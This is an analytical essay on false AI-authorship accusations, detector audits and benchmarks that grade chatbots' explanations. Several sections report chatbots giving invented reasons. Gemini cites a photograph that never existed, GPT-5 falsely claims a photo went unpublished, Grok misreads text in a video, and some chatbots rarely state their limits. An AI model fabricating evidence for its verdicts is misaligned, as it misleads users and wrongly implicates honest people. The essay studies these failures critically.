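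The next chatbot analysis, which had a far larger audience, concerned "The Serpent in the Grove", a story by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. It had won a regional Commonwealth Short Story Prize and appeared on the website of the literary magazine Granta. In May 2026 readers began to suspect that AI had written it. Heise's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize* lists their reasons: too many comparisons, strange idioms, and sentences of the form "not X, but Y". The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize* reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies AI, ran the story through the detector Pangram "off a hunch" and got a result of 100%. Nazir denied using AI.

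Granta then asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In a public statement, the magazine's publisher, Rausing (2026), quoted Claude's conclusion that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". Claude's answer also described two passages, a morning greeting and a paragraph about an acre of land, as too oddly specific for a model to produce unprompted. According to the answer, if the story had a human core, it was in these passages, and AI had elaborated around it.

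It is hard to see how Nazir could have rebutted this. Passages that sounded like a model counted as signs of AI, and the rest were credited to a human whom AI had then helped, so even a vivid, particular sentence offered in his defence would have fit the accusation. Rausing called AI the most efficient tool for exposing AI text "beyond human hunches", but also conceded that the critique might reflect the AI's own bias.

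The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, instead spent a month interviewing the regional winners and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped files, according to *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* by its director-general, Farook (2026). It chose not to use AI tools because of concerns about consent and ownership of unpublished work. On 22 June it announced that it was satisfied that AI had not written any of the winning stories. Eight days later Nazir won the overall prize, as Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) reports.

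### A percentage first, and reasons from people

A detector that gives only a score leaves the accuser to find the reasons. *Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026) describes a hypothetical professor who accuses a student because a detector returned "95% AI", and then can't explain the accusation or defend it at a hearing. In a similar case at Adelphi University in New York State, a history professor accused a first-year student, Orion Newby, of handing in an AI-generated essay after Turnitin reportedly scored it at 100%, according to LongIsland.com's *Autistic Adelphi University Student Accused By Professor of Using AI to Cheat*.

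Newby sued in July 2025. By then the university was relying on more than the score. Newsday reports that the university considered the essay "too advanced" for a first-year student. In court papers, Adelphi also cited the professor's "experience and judgment" from grading thousands of papers, the essay's content, and other factors. "Too advanced" is a judgment about Newby and only indirectly about the text. He answered that his learning and neurological disabilities, and the tutoring he received for them, had shaped how he wrote.

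On 28 January 2026 Judge Randy Sue Marber found Adelphi's decision "without valid basis and devoid of reason", as quoted in Rutgers' *Samuel Quoted in AI Lawsuit Against Student* (2026). She ordered the university to expunge Newby's record. *Court rules that university must expunge record for student*, a summary by the law firm LCW, reports that she also found the university hadn't substantially followed its own procedures. One administrator had both issued the finding and handled the appeal against it. The ruling addressed how Adelphi reached its decision, not how much a Turnitin score or a professor's feel for student prose should count in other cases.

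The Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, upheld a complaint from a student whose university had relied on Turnitin. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* quotes the adjudicator's finding that the university "didn't properly consider" the student's points and evidence, including essay planning. The university reconsidered the case and found no misconduct.

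The detector score in the Caine Prize case deserves more respect. Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza of Zimbabwe won this prize for African writing in October 2026 with "The Blue Fighter", a story about a father who ruins his family by buying exotic fish. Days later the journalist Vauhini Vara wrote in The Atlantic that the story seemed to be AI. *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that the detector Pangram had flagged all of it except an excerpt from another author's poem. Vara also gave a literary reason. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) quotes her remark that the narrator has "all the personality of a chatbot", which was "probably not coincidental". That was a reader's impression, not something Pangram had measured, and many human authors have written flat narrators, some on purpose.

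When NPR asked for comment, The Atlantic gave a much better argument, saying that Pangram had rated all 25 previous winners as fully human. Most of those authors wrote before ChatGPT came out, so their stories are a fair but small test of whether Pangram wrongly flags this kind of fiction. A detector that wrongly flagged one such story in ten would still clear 25 in a row about 7% of the time (0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.07). And if people run the winners of many prizes through a detector and write only about the ones it flags, even a very good detector will eventually produce a false accusation. The poem doesn't settle the question either, because the detector evidently reacted to something in the prose that was absent from the poem, and that could be AI or Kundizeza's style.

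The Caine Prize's board hired an independent forensic investigator to analyse the metadata of his drafts. The prize's *Press* page reports four Word documents, up to 27 hours of writing and editing, and a process that ran from April to June 2025. The board found no evidence of generative AI and let the award stand.

### How writers answer

None of these writers won by showing that their prose didn't sound like a machine, and the students in Gorichanaz's threads mostly didn't try to. They advised each other to gather notes, outlines and references, preferably handwritten, and to turn on version history so that the file would show the text growing over days. Some suggested recording the screen while working, though others thought this verged on an invasion of privacy.

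Another popular tactic was to challenge the detector, for instance by running the instructor's own writing through it. Many students also repeated the claim that a detector had flagged the Declaration of Independence. OpenAI's *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?* says that the company's own detector labelled both Shakespeare and the Declaration as AI-generated. Such examples are good evidence that a detector makes mistakes, but they don't show that it was wrong about a particular student's essay. Knowing too much about detectors could also look suspicious. Gorichanaz quotes a student who didn't know how an innocent person could explain having checked their work with one.

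Netanyahu could hold up his hand and let people count his fingers, but a writer has no equivalent proof, because the stylistic feature is often really there. If an accuser objects to "not X, but Y" and the story contains nine examples, the accuser is right about the feature. Whether the examples suggest that AI wrote the story depends, as with blur in photographs, on how much more common the feature is in AI output than in human work, which neither side usually knows. Labels like "generic" and "machine-like" are even harder to check, since nobody can count them. Researchers have measured how often language models give false reasons for their judgments about text, but a reason can be true of an essay and still mislead.

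Other people can also check a photograph against the place it shows. Fact-checkers matched the café's beams and the street in Glasgow to independent pictures. A student's essay can't be checked this way, because nobody else observed and recorded the writing.

In *AP1902-2026* (2026), Colombia's Supreme Court rejected a criminal appeal because its arguments were poor. The appeal's author had openly used AI, and the court saw confirmation of this in the text's repetitive structure, vague ideas, clipped syntax and missing names of the defendant, victim and witnesses. But the court conceded that detection tools look for traits such as verbatim passages from earlier rulings, certain words and even excellent writing, and that judges' decisions had had these traits for a very long time.

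The court also mentioned non-existent case law as a trace of AI. This is a better sign because anyone can look up a ruling, but checking takes some care. Valve complained that an 1853 case cited by LaPaglia didn't contain the words his lawyers quoted from it, which sounds like a chatbot's invention. The Volokh Conspiracy traced the words to an annotation in an old printed volume of law reports, which a legal AI platform had put online.

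### When nobody can establish who wrote it

Of the 49 students in Gorichanaz's sample, 38 said the accusation was false and 11 said they had used ChatGPT. These are anonymous self-reports, though Gorichanaz treats them as showing that 78% of the accusations were false. Innocent students have more reason to post, and some commenters advised "deny, deny" whether or not the student was guilty. *Unpacking Generative AI in Education* (2025) counted 108 Reddit posts by students describing false accusations and 118 by teachers who believed they had caught cheating. Some of those posts could be about the same essays.

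Drafts are the best evidence most writers will have, but they don't rule out that someone copied a chatbot's text by hand from another screen. One student in the threads wrote that screen recordings work "until they accuse you of using a second computer or your phone". The 27 hours of editing behind "The Blue Fighter" make it more likely, but not certain, that Kundizeza wrote the story himself. NPR reports him saying that some people still believe the Pangram score. Investigations don't all end the same way. In September 2026 the organisers of France's Prix Goncourt looked into a novel by the Haitian-Canadian author Thélyson Orélien and dropped it from their longlist, although he denied using AI.

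The Texas students who wrote a new assignment could finish the course, but their original papers may never have received a verdict. The Commonwealth prize cleared all its winners in June. In August it suspended its 2027 edition, citing the accusations against Nazir, according to The Art Hub's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize suspends 2027 edition over 2026 AI issues* (2026).

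## Audits of the tools people use

An audit can estimate how often a tool goes wrong, unlike a collection of viral mistakes, because the auditor chooses the test material in advance and counts correct answers as well as mistakes. In its 2025 test, the Tow Center gave seven chatbots (Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and two versions of ChatGPT) ten widely published photographs by news photographers, so every verdict of "AI-generated" was false. The chatbots had to say whether each photo was real and identify its location, date and source, which a fact-checker could do fairly quickly with a reverse image search. In 280 queries, they got the location, date and photographer all right only 14 times, or 5%.

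All seven chatbots called at least one of the photographs AI-generated, CJR reports, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high did so with six. Sometimes a chatbot accepted a screenshot of a photo as real but rejected a downloaded copy, or the reverse. Both copies show the same scene, so the different verdicts came from either the file or chance.

The Tow Center published the chatbots' full answers with the prompts and photographs. The chatbots often backed a false accusation by claiming that the news media had never published the photo, as GPT-5 did with the Gaza picture. The audit graded the verdicts, locations, dates and photographers, but didn't count the false reasons. CJR says nobody can know for sure how often models misrepresent their reasoning, which is true of what happens inside them. But anyone can check whether a newspaper published a photograph, so a researcher could count at least that false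 reason in the published answers.

### Detectors that give a percentage

Blachez and colleagues tested dedicated detectors for NewsGuard in late April and early May 2026, using the free or cheapest version of each. They took 15 authentic pictures related to the Iran war from news agencies, newspapers and Google Earth, then had ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok make two altered copies of each picture, for a total of 45 images. The minor edit improved the lighting and blurred unnecessary parts of the background. The major edit changed the picture's meaning, for instance by adding smoke over a nuclear facility or a missile hitting a ship.

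| Detector | Authentic pictures flagged (of 15) | Light edits flagged (of 15) | Heavy edits flagged (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| Hive | 0 | 4 | 9 or 11 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |

NewsGuard recorded only the tools' verdicts, and counted a score of 50% or more as a flag. NewsGuard gives Hive's result for the heavily edited images as both nine images and 73.33%, which would be 11 images.

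Hive and Sightengine flagged no authentic pictures as fake, but Sightengine missed two thirds of the heavy edits. A stricter detector will usually catch more fakes and wrongly flag more authentic pictures. AI or Not did better than ScamAI on both the authentic pictures and the heavy edits, so strictness alone doesn't explain ScamAI's errors.

ScamAI reports a general accuracy of 95.3% on its website but warns that accuracy varies with the type of media. If the tool wrongly flagged 4.7% of authentic pictures, the chance of six or more errors in 15 would be less than 1 in 20,000. War photographs are presumably much harder for it than whatever the company tested it on.

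Hive correctly classified all 15 authentic pictures, but that is too few to show that it rarely flags real ones. A detector that wrongly flags 18% of authentic pictures would still get all 15 right about 5% of the time (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05). Hive also wrongly flagged an authentic video during the rumours about Netanyahu's death, when users posted a Hive result that gave his café video a 96.9% probability of being AI-generated.

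Detectors did better on authentic material in a larger test. *Do tools that claim to detect AI fakes work?* (Thompson, 2026) describes more than 1,000 tests by The New York Times. Another printing of the article, *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (The New York Times, 2026), reports that the detectors recognised real images better than fake ones and also did well with real videos, such as iPhone recordings and news clips. NewsGuard's 13.33% is therefore better evidence about compressed, smoky war photographs than about photographs in general.

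### Watermark readings and what chatbots add to them

On 7 October 2026, Google opened a public website for detecting its SynthID watermark. Kohli (2026) announced the site as a standalone platform in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. The site covers tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao.

Two weeks later, Full Fact published its finding about five politicians' images that Google's detector had marked as "made or edited" with AI. Those who posted the images denied this, but a politician may not know what a staff member or an editing program did to a picture, and Ro Khanna's football photo did carry a watermark because of a small edit. Full Fact calls the images only "apparently real". But Google updated the detector after the investigation, which suggests it found something to correct.

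In February, a photographer had told Google about a similar problem. Berg (2026) said its detector labelled his authentic photographs as generated with Google AI after he edited them with masking tools in Adobe Lightroom, a standard program for photographers. He argued that this penalised careful professional work while quick snapshots passed. This is his own account of his own pictures, and neither it nor Full Fact's five images can show how often the detector errs. Full Fact's case concerns only the detector's verdicts, because a watermark reader gives no reasons for them.

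When a chatbot checks an image for a watermark, it adds words of its own to the result. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains that Gemini checks for a SynthID watermark and also uses "its own reasoning" to give the user context. Users may not be able to tell which part of the answer came from the watermark check.

The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) tested Gemini on one doctored picture and got three different answers. The White House had posted the picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest, altered so that she appeared to be crying. Gemini first responded that "technical markers" in the file indicated the use of Google's AI tools. Hours later it labeled the same picture "an authentic photograph" and described Armstrong as stoic, which matched the undoctored version. In a third test it responded that SynthID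 showed the picture was not made with Google AI.

The reporters couldn't establish whether the file contained a watermark. If it didn't, Gemini's first answer was right that somebody had doctored the picture but gave a false reason. If it did, the third answer was wrong about the watermark.

Gemini made a clearer mistake of this kind in October. For *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) had generated an image of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with Grimace, the McDonald's mascot. Gemini correctly called the image "artificially generated or edited", but added that the original photograph, without Grimace, was taken in March 2024 at Trump's golf club in West Palm Beach. Novak had made the whole scene with Gemini and could find no such photograph. When he asked for it, Gemini linked to a post that showed the two men shaking hands.

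### Fakes that chatbots accept

Chatbots seem to accept fake material as real more often than they call real material fake. For a January test reported in *AI Fools Itself* (2026), Chomnalez and Marchl made 20 videos of false news stories with OpenAI's video generator, Sora. They removed Sora's visible watermark with a free tool, uploaded the videos to three chatbots and asked both "is this real" and "is this AI-generated". Grok failed to identify the fakes in 38 of its 40 tests, ChatGPT in 37 and Gemini in 31. Refusals to answer counted as failures, so these figures are upper limits on how often each chatbot called a fake real.

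An OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged that ChatGPT can't determine whether content is AI-generated. ChatGPT's answers included this caveat in only 2.5% of the tests. The rates were also low for Gemini (10%) and Grok (13%).

The chatbots did far better when the watermark was still visible. Gemini identified every video, while ChatGPT failed in 7.5% of tests and Grok in 30%. Grok mistook one watermark for the logo of "Sora News", a broadcaster that doesn't exist. In most tests, though, the chatbots cited both the watermark and other signs of AI, such as distortions and unnatural lighting.

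Those extra signs deserve some suspicion, because the chatbots mostly failed to recognise the same videos once the watermark was gone. The watermark may have led them to detect real distortions they otherwise missed. Or they may have based their verdict on the watermark alone and then listed the usual flaws to support it. The audit graded only the verdicts, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

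Full Fact tested chatbots on claims it was about to fact-check. Shortly before publishing an article, a reporter wrote a neutral question that a reader might reasonably ask and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models. Full Fact asked again after publication. In the first five months, it found 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after.

In 14 of the 33 earlier errors, at least one chatbot accepted a fake picture or video as genuine, such as an AI-generated image of a Ryanair cabin window. In another ten, chatbots attributed real pictures or footage to the wrong place, date or event. Only one error, about the market fire in the United Arab Emirates, was a false claim that real material was AI-generated. Gemini 3.1 Pro made that error and repeated it after Full Fact published its article.

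Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so the 39 errors can't be converted into an error rate. A single error can also cover several answers, as in the entry about a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission, which covers four models. Full Fact counted some false supporting claims as well as wrong verdicts. For example, one Gemini model correctly said there were no reports of Prince William challenging London's mayor over the city's priorities, but falsely claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and cited fake news articles as evidence.

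OpenAI and Google both objected to Full Fact's method. Full Fact had reached the models through an interface for software developers, which OpenAI said wasn't the usual ChatGPT experience. OpenAI also pointed out that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures themselves. This objection is serious because a chatbot that can't open a link has to judge a picture it hasn't seen. Google said that Full Fact had used out-of-date models and that Gemini's website "consistently debunked" the same claims. But Google ran its check after Full Fact had contacted it, when Gemini could presumably find the published fact-checks.

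Google's search tools had a similar weakness a year earlier. Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) describes searches with screenshots from misleading videos about wars, an air crash and migrants' boats. For at least ten of the videos, the AI summaries did not identify them as misleading.

The answer a user gets can also depend on luck. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) drew on about 450,000 posts by Grok from 12 to 15 June 2025, of which a language model classified nearly 130,000 as related to the war. It looked closely at only 312 replies, all about one AI-generated video of a destroyed airport that had over 6.8 million views.

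DFRLab found that before a community note appeared under the fake video, 31% of Grok's replies said it showed real damage at Tel Aviv's airport. An auditor who asked only once in that period would probably have missed the error. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the destruction within the same minute. DFRLab also recorded some of Grok's reasons, including claims that text in the video read "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", when the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

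Informal tests from late 2026 suggest the problem persists. Novak asked chatbots about a fake picture of Elon Musk balancing silverware on his finger at a state dinner in September. Grok called it authentic, while Copilot answered that there wasn't enough evidence either way.

### When false accusations outnumber missed fakes

A missed fake can persuade people of an event that never happened, such as the destruction of an airport in wartime. Calling a real picture fake makes people dismiss something that did happen, and often implies that whoever took or posted the picture lied. If a company responded to the Sora results by making its chatbot flag more videos as fake, the chatbot could also mislabel more of the authentic ones.

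The Sora test contained only fakes and the Tow Center's only authentic photographs, so neither can show which error is more common in everyday use. That depends on the mix of material. Let m be the share of fakes that a chatbot accepts, f the share of authentic items that it calls fake, and b the base rate of fakes. Among N items, the chatbot accepts m × b × N fakes and wrongly accuses f × (1 − b) × N authentic items. The false accusations are more numerous whenever

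b < f / (f + m).

Suppose a chatbot accepts 90% of fakes as real, roughly as in the Sora test, and wrongly accuses an assumed 2% of authentic items. Its false accusations then outnumber the fakes it misses whenever fakes make up less than 0.02 / 0.92, or about 2.2%, of the items. If 1% of 10,000 items are fake, the chatbot misses 90 fakes and wrongly accuses 198 authentic items. It correctly flags only ten fakes, so about 95% of its accusations are false, even though it calls nearly all the items real.

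When fakes are more common, missed fakes outnumber false accusations. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) puts AI-generated false content at nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. If a quarter of the 10,000 items were fake, the same chatbot would miss 2,250 fakes and call 400 items fake, 150 of which would be authentic.

Fact-checkers look for suspicious claims, so fakes probably make up less than a quarter of the pictures that ordinary users submit. That share may still be well above the share in users' feeds, because people tend to ask about pictures they already doubt. None of these audits measured the share of fakes among the pictures users submit.

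### Photographs lightly edited with AI

The arithmetic counts every picture as either authentic or fake, but NewsGuard's lightly edited images were neither. ScamAI flagged 93% of them, while Hive and Sightengine flagged 27%. ScamAI's co-founder, Dennis Ng, told Blachez and colleagues that the company classifies a real image with an AI filter as AI-manipulated, because even a minor enhancement leaves a trace. Sightengine's founder, David Lissmyr, said its basic model is meant for fully generated or heavily edited images, and the company has other models for lighter edits.

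The companies have set their detectors to test for different things, and the detectors don't show how much editing triggers a flag, so the gap between 93% and 27% doesn't show which detector is more accurate. For 35 of NewsGuard's 45 images, at least one detector gave a different result from the rest.

The amount of editing is also a poor guide to whether a picture misleads. Khanna's AI tool blurred family photos in the background but didn't change how the picture showed the football evening. The White House's picture kept the people and setting of Armstrong's arrest but added tears to her face, and most of the detectors in The New York Times' test classified it as real. An old video with a false caption can deceive people without any AI.

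It would help to ask separately whether AI altered the file and whether the picture misrepresents what happened. A watermark can sometimes settle the first question, but the second requires other photographs or witnesses. John Swinney's party defended his edited campaign photo by telling Full Fact that "The people in the picture are 100% real". That can be true even though the writing on the signs was garbled, and a single verdict of "real" or "fake" would leave out one of these facts.

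The distinction also matters for the reasons a detector gives. "The background is unnaturally smooth" may accurately describe a lightly edited photograph and be good evidence that software blurred it, but it is very weak evidence that the people in it don't exist. NewsGuard thinks Hive may have made this sort of mistake with Netanyahu's café video, in which a filter or light edit had apparently blurred the background.

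### Unscored reasons, small samples and changing tools

An audit that grades only verdicts would give Gemini full marks for its answer about the Grimace image, even though the answer referred to a photograph that never existed. Grading the reasons would require splitting each answer into separate claims and checking each one against the picture or its history. None of these audits did this systematically. The Tow Center and DFRLab quoted false reasons but gave no rate for them, and Full Fact counted false supporting claims only when they amounted to a major error.

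The samples are also small. ScamAI made six errors on 15 pictures, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 68% for its true error rate. Running the same 15 pictures through five detectors produced 75 verdicts, and asking two questions about each of 20 videos produced 40 answers, but neither added to the number of pictures or videos tested. Most of the material came from wars, politics and viral rumours, so the results may not apply to family photos or pictures in online shops.

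Tools change faster than auditors can test them. In July 2026 Google fixed the fault Schenk had found, which had made Gemini repeat the first file's watermark result for later files in the same chat. Before the fix, an auditor who checked many files in one chat would have blamed the watermark reader for the chatbot's error. Meta, TikTok and Nvidia introduced their own detectors that same summer, according to a survey by EBU Spotlight (2026). EBU Spotlight tested a demonstration version of Nvidia's detector and got mixed results.

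Chatbot companies often replace their models without making clear which version a user is getting. NewsGuard's Sora report names the chatbots but not their models, and The Decoder could only presume that these were Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Novak's tests in September and October 2026 are more recent, but they cover only a handful of pictures, mostly fakes. They therefore reveal very little about how often the chatbots of late 2026 call authentic pictures fake.

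## Laboratory tests of whether the stated reasons are true

Checking an explanation claim by claim requires a list of what is actually wrong with the content. Jiang-Lin, Huang and colleagues (2025) drew up such lists in *TriDF* for thousands of fakes that show or imitate people. They used 51 generators to make fake counterparts of real images, videos and sound recordings, for instance by swapping a face or cloning a voice, and ended up with about 5,000 pairs. Annotators compared each fake with its original and ticked the artifacts they found on a checklist, which runs from blur and visible seams to impossible anatomy and unreadable text. At least three people checked each fake, and an artifact counted as present if a majority ticked it. The researchers did not use AI for this step because GPT-4o had detected fakes with only 59% accuracy in an earlier benchmark.

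When an AI system explains a verdict, a small language model reads the explanation and marks which artifacts on the checklist it names. Comparing the two lists gives three scores:

Cover = (artifacts both named and present) / (artifacts present)

CHAIR = 1 − (artifacts both named and present) / (artifacts named)

Hal = 1 if CHAIR is above 0, and otherwise 0

Suppose annotators found four artifacts in a fake portrait, and a detector names five: blur, a deformed hand, a wrong shadow, garbled lettering and an unnatural gaze. Only the blur and the hand are on the annotators' list. Cover is 2/4 = 0.5, and CHAIR is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Hal is 1 because at least one of the five artifacts is false. Averaged over many answers, Hal is the share of answers that name a false artifact.

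An authentic photograph has no artifacts of this kind, so a detector that names even one gets a CHAIR score of 1. Cover is undefined for these photographs because calculating it would require dividing by zero.

### What GPT-5, Gemini and Claude scored

Jiang-Lin and colleagues gave the models two tasks. In one, they told the model that the item was a deepfake and asked for a full list of its artifacts. In the other, the model first had to decide whether the item was authentic or manipulated, and then give its reasons. These are the results for images:

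| Model and task | Accuracy | Cover | CHAIR | Hal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, told it is fake | – | 0.44 | 0.65 | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, told it is fake | – | 0.55 | 0.54 | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, told it is fake | – | 0.64 | 0.62 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5, must decide | 66% | 0.27 | 0.70 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, must decide | 73% | 0.42 | 0.56 | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, must decide | 62% | 0.40 | 0.72 | 99.8% |

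Taken at face value, GPT-5's error rate was very high. When it correctly called an image fake, on average about two thirds of the artifacts it named in an answer weren't on the annotators' list, and nearly every answer included at least one unlisted artifact.

Hal makes long answers look worse than they are, because they have more chances to go wrong. Claude's answers were roughly twice as long as the other models'. When told that the image was fake, Claude found the most real artifacts, but it also named more false ones than Gemini. Telling a model that an item is fake also leads it toward that conclusion, although a suspicious user may well do the same.

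The CHAIR scores for the task in which the model must decide whether an image is real are harder to interpret, because high values mix invention with missed fakes. A model gets a CHAIR of 1 if it calls a fake real or names no artifacts. A model that misses 40% of the fakes and is wrong about half the artifacts it names in the rest therefore averages 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. A model that catches every fake but is wrong about 70% of the artifacts also scores 0.70. GPT-5's score fits either description, and its accuracy doesn't show which is correct because that figure combines real and fake images.

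On images, a small open model called MiniCPM-V 2.6 had a Cover of 0 and a CHAIR of 1, the worst possible hallucination score, in both tasks. The scoring rules also give these values to a model that names nothing, so MiniCPM-V 2.6 may not have hallucinated at all.

This also weakens one of the paper's main conclusions, that hallucination can severely disrupt detection. Across 22 models, those with a higher CHAIR score were less accurate detectors (a correlation of about −0.60). But the scoring rule gives silent models the worst CHAIR score, and these models are also poor detectors, so part of the correlation may come from the scoring. Even without that problem, poor visual perception could cause both the wrong verdicts and the false reasons.

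The answers are better evidence of invention. In one reproduced in the supplement, the open model InternVL2.5-8B listed ten things wrong with a video of a person, including the colour of the sweatshirt, slightly bent fingers and a slightly blurred background. Jiang-Lin and colleagues call this a generic list of deepfake flaws. The same list would fit many authentic videos, including Netanyahu's café video.

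Prompting a model to look for more evidence doesn't seem to be enough to stop it from inventing some. *Look Before You Judge* (2026) reports that this kind of prompting improved a model's verdicts on the TriDF benchmark and turned up more real artifacts, but left hallucination scores largely unchanged. Changing the detector itself can help more. Zhang and colleagues lowered the CHAIR hallucination score from 0.73 to 0.54 this way.

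### The missing score for authentic items

For false accusations, the most important question is which artifacts a model claims to find in authentic items. Jiang-Lin and colleagues write that their hallucination test covers real items as well as fakes, but their formulas cover only fakes, and the supplement adds no rule for authentic items. The existing formulas wouldn't work for authentic items, because a model that correctly named no artifacts in a real photograph would get a CHAIR of 1.

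When Gemini 2.5 Pro had to decide whether sound recordings were fake, its CHAIR was only 0.21, by far the best of the six models tested, but its accuracy was 48.6%, slightly worse than a coin toss.

Since every missed fake counts as 1, a CHAIR of 0.21 means Gemini missed at most 21% of the fakes and caught at least 79%. If half the recordings were authentic, as the pairing suggests, it judged at most about 18% of those correctly, because (79 + 18) / 2 is roughly its overall accuracy of 48.6%. So it probably called at least four out of five authentic recordings fake. The reasons it gave for those accusations didn't count against its excellent CHAIR score.

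### Real and fake images counted separately

Kuckreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels Don't Lie (But Your Detector Might)*, tested models on 1,000 photographs from Google's Open Images collection, 500 fully generated images and 500 photographs edited with AI. They report accuracy on real and fake images separately, which makes it possible to see how often each model wrongly rejected a photograph:

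| Model | Real photographs misjudged | Fakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.4% | 34.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.2% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 5.4% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 6.5% | 55.4% |
| SIDA-13B | 32.4% | 27.9% |

Some figures in other rows of the published results appear to be under the wrong headings. The row for Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking, for example, gives an accuracy of 67.4% on real images, 87.6% on fakes and 47.2% overall, which is impossible because the overall figure must lie between the other two. Since 67.4 is exactly the average of 87.6 and 47.2, it is almost certainly the overall figure, printed in the column for real images. The same error seems to affect several other rows, including those for Gemma and Phi-4, and the paper's discussion of how well the "Thinking" models detect fakes may be based on the misplaced numbers.

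The general models accepted most of the fakes and nearly all of the photographs as real. In everyday use, most of the images they flag as fake could still be real photographs. At these rates, Gemini 2.5 Flash would flag about 35 fakes and 65 photographs in a set of 100 fakes and 1,900 photographs.

SIDA did much worse, though its developers built it to detect fakes and explain them. It flagged 32.4% of the real photographs but only 27.9% of the fakes. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.86, so an accusation from SIDA on this collection was weak evidence that the image was real. SIDA is older than the generators behind these fakes, which probably explains why it missed so many of them, but doesn't obviously explain why it flagged so many real photographs.

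### How the DeepfakeJudge model learned to grade reasons

Checking explanations by hand is slow, so Kuckreja and colleagues also trained a model, DeepfakeJudge, to do it. Six people marked the flaws in 1,500 images they knew were fake. For edited images, they also saw the instruction given to the editing model. They labeled each flaw as one of 14 kinds, such as a shadow pointing the wrong way or a hand with the wrong number of fingers, then drew a box around it and described it briefly. GPT-4o mini turned these notes into reference explanations.

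Real photographs had no flaws to mark, and an OpenAI model wrote their reference explanations without human notes. The human evidence therefore covers only the fakes.

Training the judge required bad explanations as well as good ones, so the researchers had a model rewrite each reference explanation at lower levels of quality, down to 1 out of 5. A second model checked that each version was as bad as intended and returned it for revision if it wasn't. The researchers then fine-tuned two fairly small vision-language models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, to recognise the quality levels and choose the better of two explanations.

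One training example includes a deliberately invented false accusation about a real photograph of a man outdoors. The best explanation mentions the sharp shadow on his face and the visible pores in his skin. The worst describes shadows that contradict the sunlight, a scalp that shines like plastic and skin without pores, and concludes that the picture is fake or heavily edited. Grok and Gemini gave the same sorts of reasons in the documented cases.

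The larger judge chose the explanation that people preferred in 98.9% of pairs, but the test included only those pairs, from an initial 100, on which two annotators had already agreed. Qwen3-VL-235B, with no special training, did slightly better at 99.4%.

The judge also receives the correct label with the image. This makes the accusation against the man outdoors fairly easy to reject, because the explanation argues for the wrong verdict. An explanation that reaches the right verdict but cites a nonexistent finger is harder to spot. The reported scores don't separate these two situations, so the 98.9% figure doesn't measure how often the judge catches invented evidence.

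Kuckreja and colleagues used the smaller judge to grade the explanations of 16 models on a scale of 1 to 5. Qwen3-VL-235B had the highest average at 3.59, while Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 3.17 and SIDA averaged 2.32. They don't give separate averages for real photographs that a model wrongly called fake.

### Whether models and people agree on a good explanation

Yang and colleagues tested whether general models can judge explanations without special training. Seven models classified 500 photographs and 500 generated images and explained their verdicts. Human annotators then saw an image with two of the explanations and chose the better one, or marked the two as equally good or both bad. The same seven models had to predict the annotators' choices.

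When the annotators had picked a winner, Gemini 2.5 Pro made the same choice 88.76% of the time. Yang and colleagues compare this with the 98.3% agreement between two people and conclude that models still lag behind. But the human figure covers only the pairs in one batch of 100 where both people picked a winner. With so few pairs, 98.3% must mean one disagreement in about 60.

The gap disappears when all four answers are allowed. Two people gave the same answer 68.0% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the annotators 68.92% of the time. "Both bad" is the right answer when each explanation invents a flaw, but people apparently differ in how readily they choose it.

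The most accurate model didn't give the most preferred explanations either. GPT-4o classified 92% of the images correctly, more than any other model, but its explanations won only 33% of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 79% correctly, and its explanations won 94%. Yang and colleagues told the annotators to look beyond length and penalise hallucinations, but also found that longer, richer answers were usually better. In a follow-up test, explanations written by people won 49% of comparisons and ranked below those of both Gemini models.

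One of the paper's principles would encourage false accusations. Yang and colleagues criticise a model for accepting an image with a gibberish parking sign, which the model attributed to digital alteration of a real photograph. They argue that a single such mistake proves an image is fake, since "authentic images do not have such 'hiccups.'" They were right about this image, which was fully generated. But John Swinney's party gave much the same explanation as the model for his campaign picture, which had garbled signs and showed a real event. Saeed Ismail's blanket had garbled writing without any editing. A judge that followed this principle would reward an explanation for calling either picture fake.

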